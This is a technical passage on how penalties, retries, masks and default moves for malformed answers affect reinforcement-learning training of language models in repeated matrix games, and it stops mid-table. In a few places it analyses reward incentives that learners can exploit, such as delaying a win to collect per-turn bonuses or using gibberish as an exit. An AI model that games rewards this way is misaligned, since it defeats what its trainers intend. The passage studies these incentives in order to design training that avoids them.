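Masking makes it impossible to refuse or ask for clarification. A penalty allows both but gives them a lower reward than any legal move. If a model sometimes refuses during training, the penalty trains it to refuse less often, whatever its reason for refusing.

Sometimes the best response to a prompt is a question. In Tennant and colleagues' example stag hunt prompt, the matrix gives 3 points for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag, but the prompt also lists 4 points as the model's reward for that same outcome in the last round. A careful player might ask which number is right, but the environment would classify that question as an illegal action, just as it would a random string of letters.

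This hardly matters for studying equilibria, because the theory assumes that both players take part and understand the rules. It matters more for training moral behaviour, since refusing to take part in a harmful arrangement can be a moral choice. A designer could add a third label for declining, which a mask would allow, but the game would need payoffs for it. An easier option is to sort illegal answers into refusals, questions and formatting errors, and penalise only the formatting errors. That requires longer answers and a way to classify them, perhaps a second language model, which would make its own mistakes.

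### Trying again or substituting a move

Some designers let the model answer freely and then repair any invalid answers. The simplest repair is to ask again, as Piche and colleagues do when an answer breaks the required format. Their published training settings include no retry limit, fallback move or penalty for a failed attempt.

Retries keep the game going but may do little to prevent further errors. If the algorithm trains only on the accepted answer, it never penalizes the rejected ones. Updates from legal moves can also make illegal answers more likely. In the three-token example without a mask, a "D" with an advantage of −1 raises the score of "The" by 0.090. Moves that did better than the baseline lower it, and the two effects should cancel on average, but nothing corrects the model if it drifts toward illegal answers.

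Piche and colleagues' unstable runs show how drift can harm training. When they trained a model from the Olmo family on their negotiation game Trust-and-Split, its choices became much more random after about 400 steps, and its answers became malformed in all three runs. They attribute the instability to a growing mismatch between the probabilities recorded when the model generated its answers and those used in the update. The poor updates damaged the model's language, and the extra retries left time for fewer updates. It is unclear whether a penalty would have prevented this, since the errors seem to have been a symptom of unstable training.

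If the designer limits the number of retries, the environment needs a fallback for when they run out. Schmied and colleagues play a random move and subtract a penalty. A fixed default is simpler, but it can bias the results. Suppose the environment allows one retry and then records a defection, and suppose the model defects in 20% of its legal answers. If each attempt is illegal with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the measured defection rate is

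0.2 × (1 − p²) + p².

| Illegal attempts | Rounds in which both attempts fail | Measured defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 21% |
| 30% | 9% | 27% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |

The bias is negligible for a model that rarely makes mistakes but large for one that often does. It gets worse if failures cluster, for example because the model misunderstands the prompt. If 30% of first attempts are illegal and 80% of the retries after them also fail, the environment substitutes a defection in 24% of rounds, and the measured defection rate is 39%. A small model could then appear more selfish than a large one when it is only worse at following the format.

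In a repeated game, the substituted moves also affect later rounds. Suppose two models both play grim, which defects in every round after the other player defects. Neither would defect first, but each has a 9% chance per round of failing twice. The probability that ten rounds pass without a substituted defection is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. In the other 85% of games, at least one player responds to a defection that neither player chose.

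A default of cooperation would bias the measurement in the opposite direction. For models that are no longer learning, a researcher can instead leave the failed rounds out of the count and report how many there were, or give the range of possible results. If the model fails twice in 9% of rounds and defects in 20% of the rest, its defection rate is between 18% and 27%, depending on whether the failures count as cooperation or defection. Neither method undoes the effect of substituted moves on later rounds, so the environment should also keep those moves out of the history the players see.

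A default move also changes what the model learns during training. If the environment scores an illegal answer as a defection, the model gets 4 points for gibberish when its opponent cooperates. The algorithm then reinforces the gibberish as it would a deliberate defection, so the rate of illegal answers may rise as the model learns to defect. To avoid this, the designer can use the default move to set only the opponent's payoff and give the model r_null.

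## Does the penalty change which strategies are best?

A penalty should get the model to choose legal actions without changing which strategies are best. In a single round, it does this if r_null is below the maximin value, the most a player can guarantee itself with legal moves. Every penalty that Garcia Segura and colleagues and Tennant and colleagues used is well below this value. In repeated games, whether the best strategies change also depends on whether an illegal action uses up a round, whether it lowers the opponent's payoff and whether play continues afterwards.

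### The condition for one round

If an illegal action yields r_null whatever the opponent does, it is strictly dominated exactly when r_null < v, where v is the maximin value of the legal game.

If r_null is below v, some legal move or mix of legal moves has an expected payoff of at least v against every opponent, so it always beats the illegal action on average. If r_null is equal to v or higher, no legal move or mix beats the illegal action against every opponent, because the opponent always has a reply that holds the player's expected payoff to v or less. Adding the illegal action to the mix doesn't change this, because the mix can only average more than r_null if its legal part does.

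No equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action, since a player using one could earn more by switching to the strategy that dominates it. The original equilibria remain equilibria, because a player earns at least v in each of them and would earn less by switching to an illegal action. The augmented game therefore has the same equilibria as the original.

This assumes that moving legally is still worthwhile when the opponent's action is illegal. Suppose the environment subtracted 1 point from both players whenever either broke the format. If both always answered with gibberish, neither could gain by moving legally alone, so mutual gibberish would be an equilibrium. Garcia Segura and colleagues avoid this by discarding the round for a player who moved legally when the opponent did not, so legal moves are evaluated only on rounds in which both players moved legally.

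The table compares the penalties with the maximin values. The last four rows are the rewards that Tennant and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Game or reward | Worst legal payoff | Maximin value | r_null | Distance below the maximin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Garcia Segura and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Chicken, severe crash | −5 | 1 | −6 | 7 |
| Stag hunt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
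| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Game payoff (Tennant and colleagues) | 0 | 1 | −6 | 7 |
| Utilitarian | 2 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Combined | −2 | 0 or 1 | −6 | 6 or 7 |

Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, swerving in chicken and hunting hare in the stag hunt each guarantee at least 1 point. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating guarantees at least 4, so the best legal strategy would still be best even if an illegal action earned +3. The combined reward has two values because it depends on whether the opponent has just cooperated.

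In matching pennies, heads and tails can each lose and score −1, but choosing between them at random with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does. A penalty of −0.5 is therefore low enough for this mix to dominate the illegal action, although neither heads nor tails dominates it alone.

### What a stricter penalty adds

Garcia Segura and colleagues set r_null below the worst legal payoff. This is stricter than the equilibrium argument requires, but it ensures that an illegal action earns less than any legal one in every round.

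With r_null at 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is still mutual defection. But against a defector, cooperating earns a reward of 0 and an illegal action earns 0.5. Suppose a model facing a constant defector cooperates 80% of the time, defects 10% of the time and gives an illegal answer 10% of the time. Its average reward is 0.15, so an illegal action has an advantage of +0.35, and training initially makes it more likely. This reverses only after the model defects often enough to raise its average reward above 0.5. With r_null at −1, the same model's average reward is 0, and an illegal action has an advantage of −1 from the start.

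The same difference is larger in Chicken. A penalty of 0 would be below the maximin value of 1 but 5 points better than a crash. Two models that often crashed could learn to prefer gibberish to going straight, even though swerving would give a higher reward than either.

The guarantee applies only to the immediate reward. When the algorithm also credits an action with later payoffs, an illegal action followed by a lucky round can still score higher than a legal action followed by an unlucky one. For example, an illegal action at −1 followed by successful exploitation at 4 totals 3 points, while cooperating with a defector and then defecting together totals 1. These cases should average out over many samples, but they make the one-point gap less protective in a 20-round game than in a single round.

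### Illegal actions as an exit

If the payoff for an illegal action is above the maximin value, the action becomes a useful third move. The next table shows what happens in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| r_null | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Worst choice | Worst choice |
| Between 0 and 1 | Worst choice | Better than cooperating, worse than defecting |
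| Between 1 and 3 | Worst choice | Best choice |
| Between 3 and 4 | Better than cooperating, worse than defecting | Best choice |
| Above 4 | Best choice | Best choice |

Once r_null exceeds 1, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either player would score higher by producing gibberish. A similar game is the optional prisoner's dilemma, in which players may decline to play. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes worked on this option in the 1990s, and Christoph Hauert and colleagues later studied it in evolutionary models.

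In the usual version, both players receive the exit payoff if either leaves. If that payoff is 2, both players leaving is an equilibrium, since a player who stays while the other leaves still gets 2. A researcher who looked only at the reward might think the models had escaped mutual defection when they had stopped playing.

An exit also weakens punishment in the repeated game. Against grim, which defects forever after one defection, a player with no exit can expect 1 point per round after cheating. If leaving gives 2 points, the cheater can get 2 per round instead. The patience (discount factor) needed to sustain cooperation rises from (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3 to (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. At an exit payoff of 3, no player who discounts the future would be patient enough.

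A designer is unlikely to set r_null to 2 deliberately but could create an exit by accident. Giving unparseable answers a reward of zero doesn't change the equilibrium in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Under the deontological reward, however, zero is the best outcome, so an illegal action would earn as much as obeying the norm. Flipping the signs of the prisoner's dilemma payoffs to −4, −3, −1 and 0 lowers the maximin value to −3, so even a penalty of −1 becomes an exit.

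### Illegal actions in repeated games

In a repeated game, an action that loses points immediately can still be worth choosing for its effect on the opponent's later moves. Garcia Segura et al. and Tennant et al. largely rule this out for illegal actions by leaving them out of the history that the opponent responds to, so an illegal action works like passing.

Passing is never worthwhile if it uses up a round and r_null is below v. Suppose a player passes once in a 20-round game and moves legally in the other 19 rounds. The player could instead make the same 19 legal moves first and play its maximin strategy in the last round. An opponent who responds only to recorded moves would behave the same way in the first 19 rounds, so the second plan earns the same from them and at least v, instead of r_null, from the remaining one. (This assumes that the opponent always moves legally and doesn't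 know the round number, and that later points count fully, as they do in Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiments.)

The condition changes if the environment replaces the illegal round with a new one. The player then still plays all 20 legal rounds, and each illegal action adds r_null to the total. The threshold is therefore zero, because any positive r_null would let the player raise its total by acting illegally, and without a retry limit it could do so forever. The reward of +3 that was safe under the utilitarian reward in a single round would encourage illegal actions here. In the sign-flipped prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of −1 would now work, because an illegal action no longer lets the player avoid a round with a negative payoff.

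### Illegal actions as a threat

The situation is different if a player's illegal action costs the opponent that round's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who defects normally gets at least 1 point per round. If the opponent instead gets 0 whenever the player's output is illegal, the player can punish the opponent more harshly with an illegal action than by defecting.

The threat of playing an illegal action can create new equilibria in a game of known length. Suppose two players plan to cooperate in the first of three rounds and defect in the other two, for a total of 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 each. A player who defects in the first round gets 4 in that round. If the other player can only respond by defecting, the early defector's total is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is better than 5. If the other player responds with two illegal actions, the total is 4 + 0 + 0 = 4, which is worse. The threat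 therefore makes first-round cooperation part of a Nash equilibrium, even though the illegal action is strictly dominated in every round.

The threat isn't credible, though. A punisher who carries it out at r_null = −1 loses 2 points over the last two rounds, while defecting would earn at least 2, so a self-interested player would abandon the punishment. To rule out such threats, game theorists often require subgame perfection: a strategy must remain a best reply after every possible history. With that requirement, backward induction again leads to defection in all three rounds.

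Under Garcia Segura and colleagues' discard rule, the threat is weaker still, because no training sample records a low payoff for the opponent and the next prompt contains no sign of a punishment. If a new round replaces the discarded one, the opponent loses nothing. If not, the opponent misses that round's payoff, and an algorithm that credits earlier moves with later payoffs could still detect the loss. In a game where the opponent expected a negative payoff, losing the round would benefit it.

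A shaper could in principle also use illegal actions to stop its opponent from learning from certain rounds, since those rounds are discarded. For example, it could produce illegal actions after histories that usually lead the opponent to defect, so that training rarely rewards those defections. The players move at the same time, so the shaper would have to predict the defection from the history. It would also receive r_null each time. Only 2% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma were illegal, so a shaper could have used this strategy only rarely.

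### When an illegal action ends the game

Subtracting 4 from every payoff in the severe-crash version of chicken gives −1 for going straight against a driver who swerves, −2 for mutual swerving, −3 for swerving alone and −9 for a crash. The one-point rule would then set r_null at −10, which works if an illegal action only replaces the payoff for one round. If an illegal action ends the game, the designer has to compare r_null with the value of all remaining rounds.

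The penalty fails to deter illegal actions if they end a 20-round game of Chicken. Always swerving guarantees a total of at least −60, and going straight every round would total −20 even if the opponent always swerved. An illegal action such as producing gibberish in the first round ends the game with a total of −10, so it is the best choice whatever the opponent does.

The incentive changes as the game goes on:

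- With more than ten rounds left, quitting is always best.
- With four to nine rounds left, the best choice depends on how the opponent plays.
- With three rounds or fewer left, swerving to the end guarantees at least −9, so quitting is never best.

With exactly ten rounds left, quitting only ties with the best possible legal result. The penalty would have to be below −60 to make quitting strictly dominated from the start.

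With n rounds left and no discounting, r_null has to be below n × v, where v is the maximin value of a single round. If v is positive, this condition is hardest to meet in the last round, where it is the same as in a single-round game; if v is negative, it is hardest to meet at the start. A designer who wants illegal actions to end the game should therefore shift the payoffs until v is at least zero. With the original chicken payoffs, swerving guarantees 20 points over 20 rounds, so even a small penalty would be enough.

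The penalty of −10 that Yuan and colleagues use is low enough for their games, but their small bonus for each valid action adds up to more in longer games. A tic-tac-toe player who could win on the third move but waits until the fifth gets two extra bonuses of 0.05. Yuan and colleagues also include what they call a length penalty, but their formula gives a bonus of up to 0.5 points per turn that shrinks as the answer gets longer. For answers of 1,000 tokens, this bonus is about 0.26. Two extra turns would then add about 0.61 points in total, while a win is worth 2 points more than a draw. Delaying a certain win would raise the player's expected reward as long as the delay led to a draw less than about 30% of the time.

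A matrix game with a fixed number of rounds doesn't have this problem. If every illegal action uses up a round, a bonus for legal moves has the same effect on the best strategies as lowering r_null by the same amount.

Ending the game also creates a much larger threat. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who defected in the first round and then faced constant defection would earn 4 + 9 = 13 points. If the other player ended the game after the first round, the defector would keep only 4. The player who ended the game would take the penalty and lose its own remaining payoffs, so the threat is no more credible than before. But a learner that happened to encounter it would have a stronger reason to cooperate.

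### Why reward-shaping theorems don't cover the penalty

Reward shaping means adding rewards to make learning easier. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping, a form that never changes which strategies are best. That guarantee does not cover a legality penalty.

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When play moves from state s to state s′, the player receives an additional reward of

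F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game, the potential added on arriving in each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total discounted bonus is −Φ(starting state). No action can change this amount, so the ranking of strategies stays the same.

The result also holds with several players. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves this for games in which the players' interests may partly coincide. It also shows that if a shaping reward is not potential-based, there may be some game whose equilibria it changes.

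Potential-based shaping uses a potential that depends only on the state, whereas a legality penalty depends on the action. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' set-up, an illegal action leaves the recorded history unchanged, so s′ = s. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is then Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so potential-based shaping can't penalise an illegal action.

Recording illegal actions in the state doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the state after an illegal action has a potential of −2 and all other states have a potential of 0. The player loses 2 points on entering that state and gets them back on leaving it. If the player always gets the points back, it has no lasting reason to avoid the penalty.

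A designer wants illegal actions to do worse than legal ones, so a method that preserves the existing ranking is unsuitable. The penalty has to be justified by showing that illegal actions are dominated. The converse in *Policy Invariance* doesn't contradict this, because it shows only that an arbitrary shaping reward can change the equilibria of some game, not that a low r_null changes the equilibria of this one.

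*ARMS* (2026) gives a different test for deterministic environments. If two reward functions rank all of a player's possible sequences of play in the same order when the other players' strategies are held fixed, that player's best replies are the same under both. If this holds for every player, the Nash equilibria are also the same.

Changing the size of a penalty can fail this test and still leave the best replies unchanged. In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits the opponent 19 times and produces one illegal action scores 75 points at r_null = −1, more than the 60 points for mutual cooperation throughout. At r_null = −100, the same sequence scores −24, less than mutual cooperation. The order has changed, but the best reply to an opponent who always cooperates is still to defect in all 20 rounds. The second half of the argument in *ARMS* still applies, because the equilibria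 stay the same if every player's best replies do.

Neither approach determines how quickly a model learns. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that even potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the scenario and the potentials. So two penalties with the same equilibria can produce different training runs.

### What independent learners converge to

Garcia Segura and colleagues' baseline runs, in which both models are independent learners, provide the most direct comparison with these predictions. The payoffs below are averages per round after training.

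| Game | Equilibrium payoffs | Average payoffs of the two learners | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 each | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5 |
| Chicken, severe crash | 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or about 1.86 each | 2.00 and 2.00 | 10 |
| Matching pennies | 0 each | −0.03 and 0.03 | 5 |
| Stag hunt | 4 each, 2 each or 1 each | 1.30 and 1.30 | 10 |

The averages for chicken and the stag hunt combine runs that ended differently. Every chicken run ended with one player earning about 3 and the other about 1, so an average of 2.00 means that each player earned the higher payoff in five of the ten runs. In the stag hunt, nine runs ended with both players hunting hare and one with both hunting stag, which gives an average of (9 × 1 + 1 × 4)/10 = 1.3.

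All of these are equilibria of the original games, as the dominance result predicts. The averages leave out rounds with illegal actions, though, so the match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. In the augmented prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium contains no illegal actions, but about 2% remained after training. Since the incentives all favor legal actions, these are probably due to incomplete learning rather than strategy.

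Matching pennies also shows that training may not find the right equilibrium even when the payoff matrix has it. With the settings used for the other games, the learners settled on fixed choices, which can't be an equilibrium because the losing player would always do better by switching. Garcia Segura and colleagues then cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and gave prediction errors less weight, but kept r_null one point below the worst payoff. After these changes, the players' payoffs stayed close to zero.

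Piche and colleagues trained independent learners from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. These models also drifted towards mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, even though badly formatted answers led to retries instead of a penalty.

The same thing happened in Split No-Comm, a negotiation game where two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player values an item at 1 or 10 points, and both can see all the values. They state how many of each item they want, and if they ask for too many, the game divides the items in proportion to their requests. The learners asked for as much as possible of everything, including items they valued less. The incentives of a single round favour this, since asking for more of an item always increases a player's share. A Qwen model averaged 83.45 points per round in three runs in which it also played against older copies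 of itself, close to the 82.5 that two completely greedy players earn. Models trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 109.8 in the main experiment.

Mutual defection thus appeared with a penalty of −1 and with retries. Tennant and colleagues' models also mostly defected when rewarded with the game's payoffs, with a penalty of −6. These results are reasonable evidence that the penalty does not cause independent learners to defect. They are weak evidence about anything more specific, because the studies also differed in other ways. Piche and colleagues used different models, a different algorithm and a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues used the same base model, basic algorithm and payoffs as Garcia Segura and colleagues, but a different prompt. Tennant and colleagues' models may have defected because they received credit only for the current round.

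The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor test of whether the size of the penalty matters. Defection is the best legal move in a single round, so the theory predicts the same outcome for every r_null below 1. A better experiment would use the same model and prompt with penalties of −6, −1, 0.5 and 2. In theory, the first three should end in mutual defection, perhaps after more illegal actions at 0.5, and the models should stop making legal moves only at 2.

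The stag hunt would be more informative about penalties that are all low enough. Its equilibria stay the same, but the penalty could still influence which one the learners reach, and the dominance result doesn't predict which. Ten runs would be too few to detect this influence. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% in the share of runs that end with both players hunting hare would take about 60 runs for each penalty, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

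## Does the penalty hide the difference between legal moves?

A penalty below the maximin value doesn't change the equilibria, however severe it is. But the learning algorithm often divides each batch of rewards by its standard deviation, so one very low reward can make the legal moves look almost equally good.

### One group of eight answers

Suppose a model answers the same prompt eight times while its opponent defects. The model defects in four answers, earning 1 point each, and cooperates in three, earning 0 each. The remaining answer is illegal and earns r_null. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

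| r_null | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of defecting | Advantage of cooperating | Advantage of the illegal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.375 | 0.70 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −6 | −0.25 | 2.22 | +0.56 | +0.11 | −2.59 |
| −100 | −12 | 33.3 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

With a penalty of −1, training encourages defecting, the better legal move here, and discourages cooperating. With −6, the illegal answer pulls the mean reward below zero, so cooperating also counts as better than average. With −100, training reinforces cooperating almost as strongly as defecting.

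Subtracting the mean makes cooperation's advantage positive but preserves the 1-point difference between the moves. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks this difference as the penalty grows, from 1.44 at a penalty of −1 to 0.45 at −6 and 0.03 at −100.

The larger penalty discourages illegal answers only slightly more than the smaller one. When one answer in a group of eight is illegal, its advantage can't fall below −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the penalty. Changing the penalty from −6 to −100 makes that advantage about 2% more negative, but it shrinks the difference between the legal moves' advantages by 93%.

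### How rare illegal answers have to be

If a share e of the answers is illegal, the variance of the rewards is

e(1 − e)(m − r_null)² + (1 − e)s²,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the legal payoffs. The first term comes from the gap between legal and illegal answers, and the second from differences among the legal payoffs. The gap is squared, so a large penalty can dominate the variance even when illegal answers are rare.

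Suppose the opponent defects and the model's legal answers are half cooperation and half defection, so that m and s are both 0.5. With no illegal answers, the two moves are 2 standard deviations apart. The next table shows this gap when some answers are illegal, for a mild penalty and the three values Tennant and colleagues tried.

| Share of illegal answers | r_null = −1 | r_null = −6 | r_null = −15 | r_null = −100 |
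|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.85 | 1.43 | 0.31 |

When 2% of answers are illegal, a penalty of −100 accounts for 99.9% of the variance in reward. This penalty contributes as much variance as the legal payoffs when only about one answer in 40,000 is illegal. For a penalty of −6, the two contributions are equal when one answer in 169 is illegal, and for −1, when one in nine is.

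The penalty usually does less damage than it does against a constant defector. If the opponent also mixes its moves, so that payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equally common, its choices already add a lot of variance, and the legal moves are only 0.63 standard deviations apart even with no illegal answers. At a 2% illegal rate, the gap falls to 0.62 with a penalty of −1, 0.52 with −6 and 0.07 with −100. Under these conditions, a penalty of −6 moderately obscures the difference between the legal moves, while −100 still hides nearly all of it.

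The results of Tennant and colleagues fit this. Their models learned clear preferences between the legal moves with a penalty of −6, so the penalty evidently didn't hide the difference completely. But the calculation doesn't explain why their utilitarian models took longest to settle. When 2% of moves are illegal and the opponent defects, the legal moves are 1.25 standard deviations apart under the utilitarian reward and 0.97 under the game's payoffs. When the opponent cooperates, the figures are 1.09 and 0.70. If the penalty were the main cause of slow learning, the models trained on the game's payoffs should have settled more slowly than the utilitarian ones.

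### An early push towards the more common move

A heavy penalty can also favour whichever legal move the model already makes more often. In the simple case where training adjusts each action's score separately, the average gradient on a score is the action's probability multiplied by its advantage. When a large penalty gives both legal moves similar positive advantages, the more common move's score therefore increases more on average.

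Consider a model that cooperates 70% of the time, defects 20% and answers illegally 10%, against an opponent who always defects. The average pushes after normalisation are

| r_null | Push on cooperating | Push on defecting |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.13 | +0.33 |
| −6 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| −100 | +0.23 | +0.07 |

With a penalty of −1, the model immediately starts learning to defect. With −6, the relative odds of the two legal moves don't change at first, and with −100, the model initially shifts towards cooperating, although defecting has the higher payoff.

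The effect fades as illegal answers become rare, so in the prisoner's dilemma it should only delay defection. But in chicken and the stag hunt, the starting probabilities can determine which equilibrium the players reach, so a penalty that strengthens the model's existing preference during the first updates could change the final outcome. A language model's scores share weights, so the actual updates will be less regular than those described here.

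### Batches of 3, 5 and 100

Tennant and colleagues used batches of five answers against tit-for-tat and three against another model. Garcia Segura and colleagues used batches of 100. If 2% of answers are illegal, about 94% of batches of three, 90% of batches of five and 13% of batches of 100 contain no illegal answer.

If the algorithm normalises each batch separately, the penalty therefore affects a smaller share of updates when batches are small. At r_null = −100, nine out of ten batches of five keep the full difference between the legal moves, and the tenth loses almost all of it. With batches of 100, the penalty shrinks the difference in nearly every update.

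In a small batch, the model may make the same move every time, which leaves nothing to compare. This happens in 73% of batches of three if the model defects 90% of the time. Luck also matters more in small batches. If one defection meets a defector and two cooperations meet cooperators, the rewards are 1, 3 and 3, so cooperating looks better. Tennant and colleagues also accumulated gradients over four steps, which smooths the updates but doesn't restore a difference that normalisation has already removed.

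The protection disappears if the software keeps a running standard deviation across batches. For their reward scaling, Tennant and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Logan Engstrom and colleagues, whose method uses a rolling statistic. Suppose 10% of the first 500 answers are illegal, none are illegal afterwards, and the software weights all answers equally. With a penalty of −100, the early illegal answers still shrink the rewards after 5,000 answers, leaving the legal moves only 0.10 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.23 with a penalty of −6.

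Turning off reward normalisation may not avoid the problem. PPO's value function learns to predict the average reward, including penalties, so subtracting its prediction has much the same effect as subtracting the mean. PPO implementations also commonly normalise the advantages within each batch.

### Why the KL penalty starts to matter more

When normalisation shrinks the difference between the legal moves, the KL penalty stays the same size. The penalty is then larger relative to that difference, so it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour.

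Take again a model that originally defects 30% of the time, with a KL coefficient β of 0.2. The ideal policy multiplies its odds of defecting by exp(gain from defecting / β), so with 2% illegal answers and the differences from the second table above, it defects in

- more than 99.9% of legal answers with a penalty of −1
- 98% with −6
- 38% with −100.

A researcher who saw the 38% might conclude that the model had a stable preference for cooperating, when the illegal-action penalty had only made the incentive to defect too small to overcome the KL penalty. But a heavy illegal-action penalty should also reduce the illegal rate, and the difference between legal moves then recovers unless a running standard deviation keeps it small.

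An adaptive KL coefficient could compensate by falling when the model changes too little. Both UCL groups (Tennant et al. and Garcia Segura et al.) used TRL's adaptive controller with its default settings. But each update can change the coefficient by a fraction of at most 0.2 × batch size / horizon, and the default horizon is 10,000. That is 0.2% per update with batches of 100 and 0.01% with batches of five, so 1,000 updates with batches of five can lower the coefficient by only about 10%.

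The default target of 6 also suits long replies better than one-word answers. If the original model gives a label with probability 0.3, a model that always chooses that label has a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The controller therefore keeps lowering the coefficient at its maximum rate, whether or not the penalty is hiding the payoffs.

The interaction matters much less in Piche and colleagues' experiments, because even a difference of 0.07 standard deviations is large compared with their highest KL coefficient, 0.001.

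### When the penalty is too weak

A mild penalty can fail if the model has a strong habit of answering in another way. For example, the original model might begin 90% of its answers with an explanation, which makes them illegal, while legal moves earn 1 point each because both players defect. With r_null = −1 and β = 0.2, the ideal policy answers illegally about 0.04% of the time. If all the rewards, including r_null, are divided by five but β is not, that figure rises to 55%, because the gap between legal and illegal rewards falls from 2 to 0.4.

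Normalisation removes this dependence on scale, so it makes a mild penalty more reliable, but it makes an extreme one more harmful.

In repeated games, a small penalty is easy to miss because the algorithm credits each action with later payoffs as well as its own. If payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 are equally common and independent, the total from 19 later rounds has a standard deviation of 6.9 points. An illegal action at −1 scores only 3 points below the average legal payoff, so it would take about 21 illegal samples for the gap to reach twice its standard error. At −6, it would take about three. This is a reasonable argument for a somewhat heavier penalty in repeated games, although a good value function would remove some of the noise.

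### When every answer is illegal

GRPO provides no learning signal from a group in which every answer is illegal. If all eight rewards are −6, the mean is also −6 and every advantage is zero. A penalty of −1 or −100 would give the same result. The same happens with the group baseline of Piche and colleagues.

A larger group helps if legal answers are only moderately rare. If 90% of answers are illegal, every answer is illegal in 43% of groups of eight but only 0.1% of groups of 64. If 99% are illegal, those figures rise to 92% and 53%, so even large groups often provide no information.

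PPO can still learn something at first, because its value function doesn't yet predict the penalty. If an answer earns −6 when the prediction is zero, its advantage is negative and the update makes it less likely. But the lost probability goes to other answers in proportion to how likely they already were. If the model usually starts with "I", penalising that word may mostly make it start with "The" more often. Once the value function predicts −6 accurately, even this weak effect disappears.

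About one in six of the early runs by Tennant and colleagues never produced a legal token. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering legally each time would have a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 answers, the length of a full run against tit-for-tat. If these runs were that long, the model's chance of answering legally must have been extremely low or have fallen soon after training began. Tennant and colleagues were still trying different labels and settings, so the cause could have been a bad label rather than the penalty.

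Excluding failed runs from the analysis makes sense in a study of how moral rewards affect play, but it would hide much of the harm done by a bad penalty. If half the runs failed at one value of r_null and none failed at another, the remaining runs could look equally good. A comparison of penalties should therefore report how many runs failed at each value.

### Illegal answers that are easier to predict

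Some of the shapers trained by Garcia Segura and colleagues learned to produce illegal tokens because these made prediction easier for the value function. PPO minimises the sum of a policy loss, which encourages actions with higher rewards, and a weighted prediction loss, which penalises errors in the value function.

A shaper's value function begins with random weights, so its first predictions of the total over 100 rounds are poor. If it predicts zero and the shaper then earns 300 points, the squared error is 90,000. An independent learner earning at the same rate over 20 rounds gets 60 points, so with the same prediction its squared error is 3,600. Reward scaling lowers both figures, but a game five times as long still produces 25 times the error. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that the initial prediction loss exceeded the policy loss by orders of magnitude, causing large gradients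 and unstable training.

Standard PPO doesn't directly reward the shaper for being predictable, although their description makes it sound as though it does. PPO treats the observed returns as fixed numbers when it calculates the prediction loss. The gradient of that loss can improve the prediction for an action the model has taken, but it can't steer the model towards a different action whose return would be easier to predict.

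A more likely explanation is that large prediction errors change the weights that the value function shares with the policy, and this happens to damage the output format. Once nearly all the answers are illegal, every round earns −1, and the value function soon predicts the total accurately, so the prediction loss becomes small. Because every answer earns the same reward, the policy loss also does little to move the model back toward legal moves. Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why the problem appeared in long trials with a new value function.

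Their remedy was to lower the weight on the prediction loss, which ranged from 0.003 to 0.00005 across experiments. They used the lowest weight in the version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper 6 points for mutual cooperation. Returns can reach 600 there, so prediction errors can be larger. Too low a weight would eventually leave the value function poorly trained and the advantages noisy, so the aim is to balance the two losses.

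Results under the default settings varied widely between runs, so Garcia Segura and colleagues also lowered the shapers' learning rate and, in some experiments, narrowed PPO's clipping range. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, they set the range to 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2, so within an update there is no further gain from raising a well-rewarded token's probability once it has grown by 0.01%.

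The independent learners' illegal answers were a separate problem, since these agents only had to predict rewards over 20 rounds. Three changes to the training settings stabilised them:

- a lower learning rate, so that each batch changes the weights less
- a single pass over each batch, so that a lucky illegal answer isn't reinforced several times
- reward scaling, so that the size of the payoffs doesn't determine the size of the updates.

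Garcia Segura and colleagues don't report the effect of each change separately. The effect of the third, reward scaling, also depends on the size of the illegal-action penalty. With their mild penalty of r_null = −1, scaling barely affects the difference between legal moves, but with −100 it could have made training look stable while leaving the models with little reason to prefer one legal move over the other.

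### Changing how the algorithm handles the penalty

The next table applies several possible repairs to the original group of eight answers, with the environment still charging −100 for the illegal one.

| Treatment of the rewards | Defect | Cooperate | Illegal |
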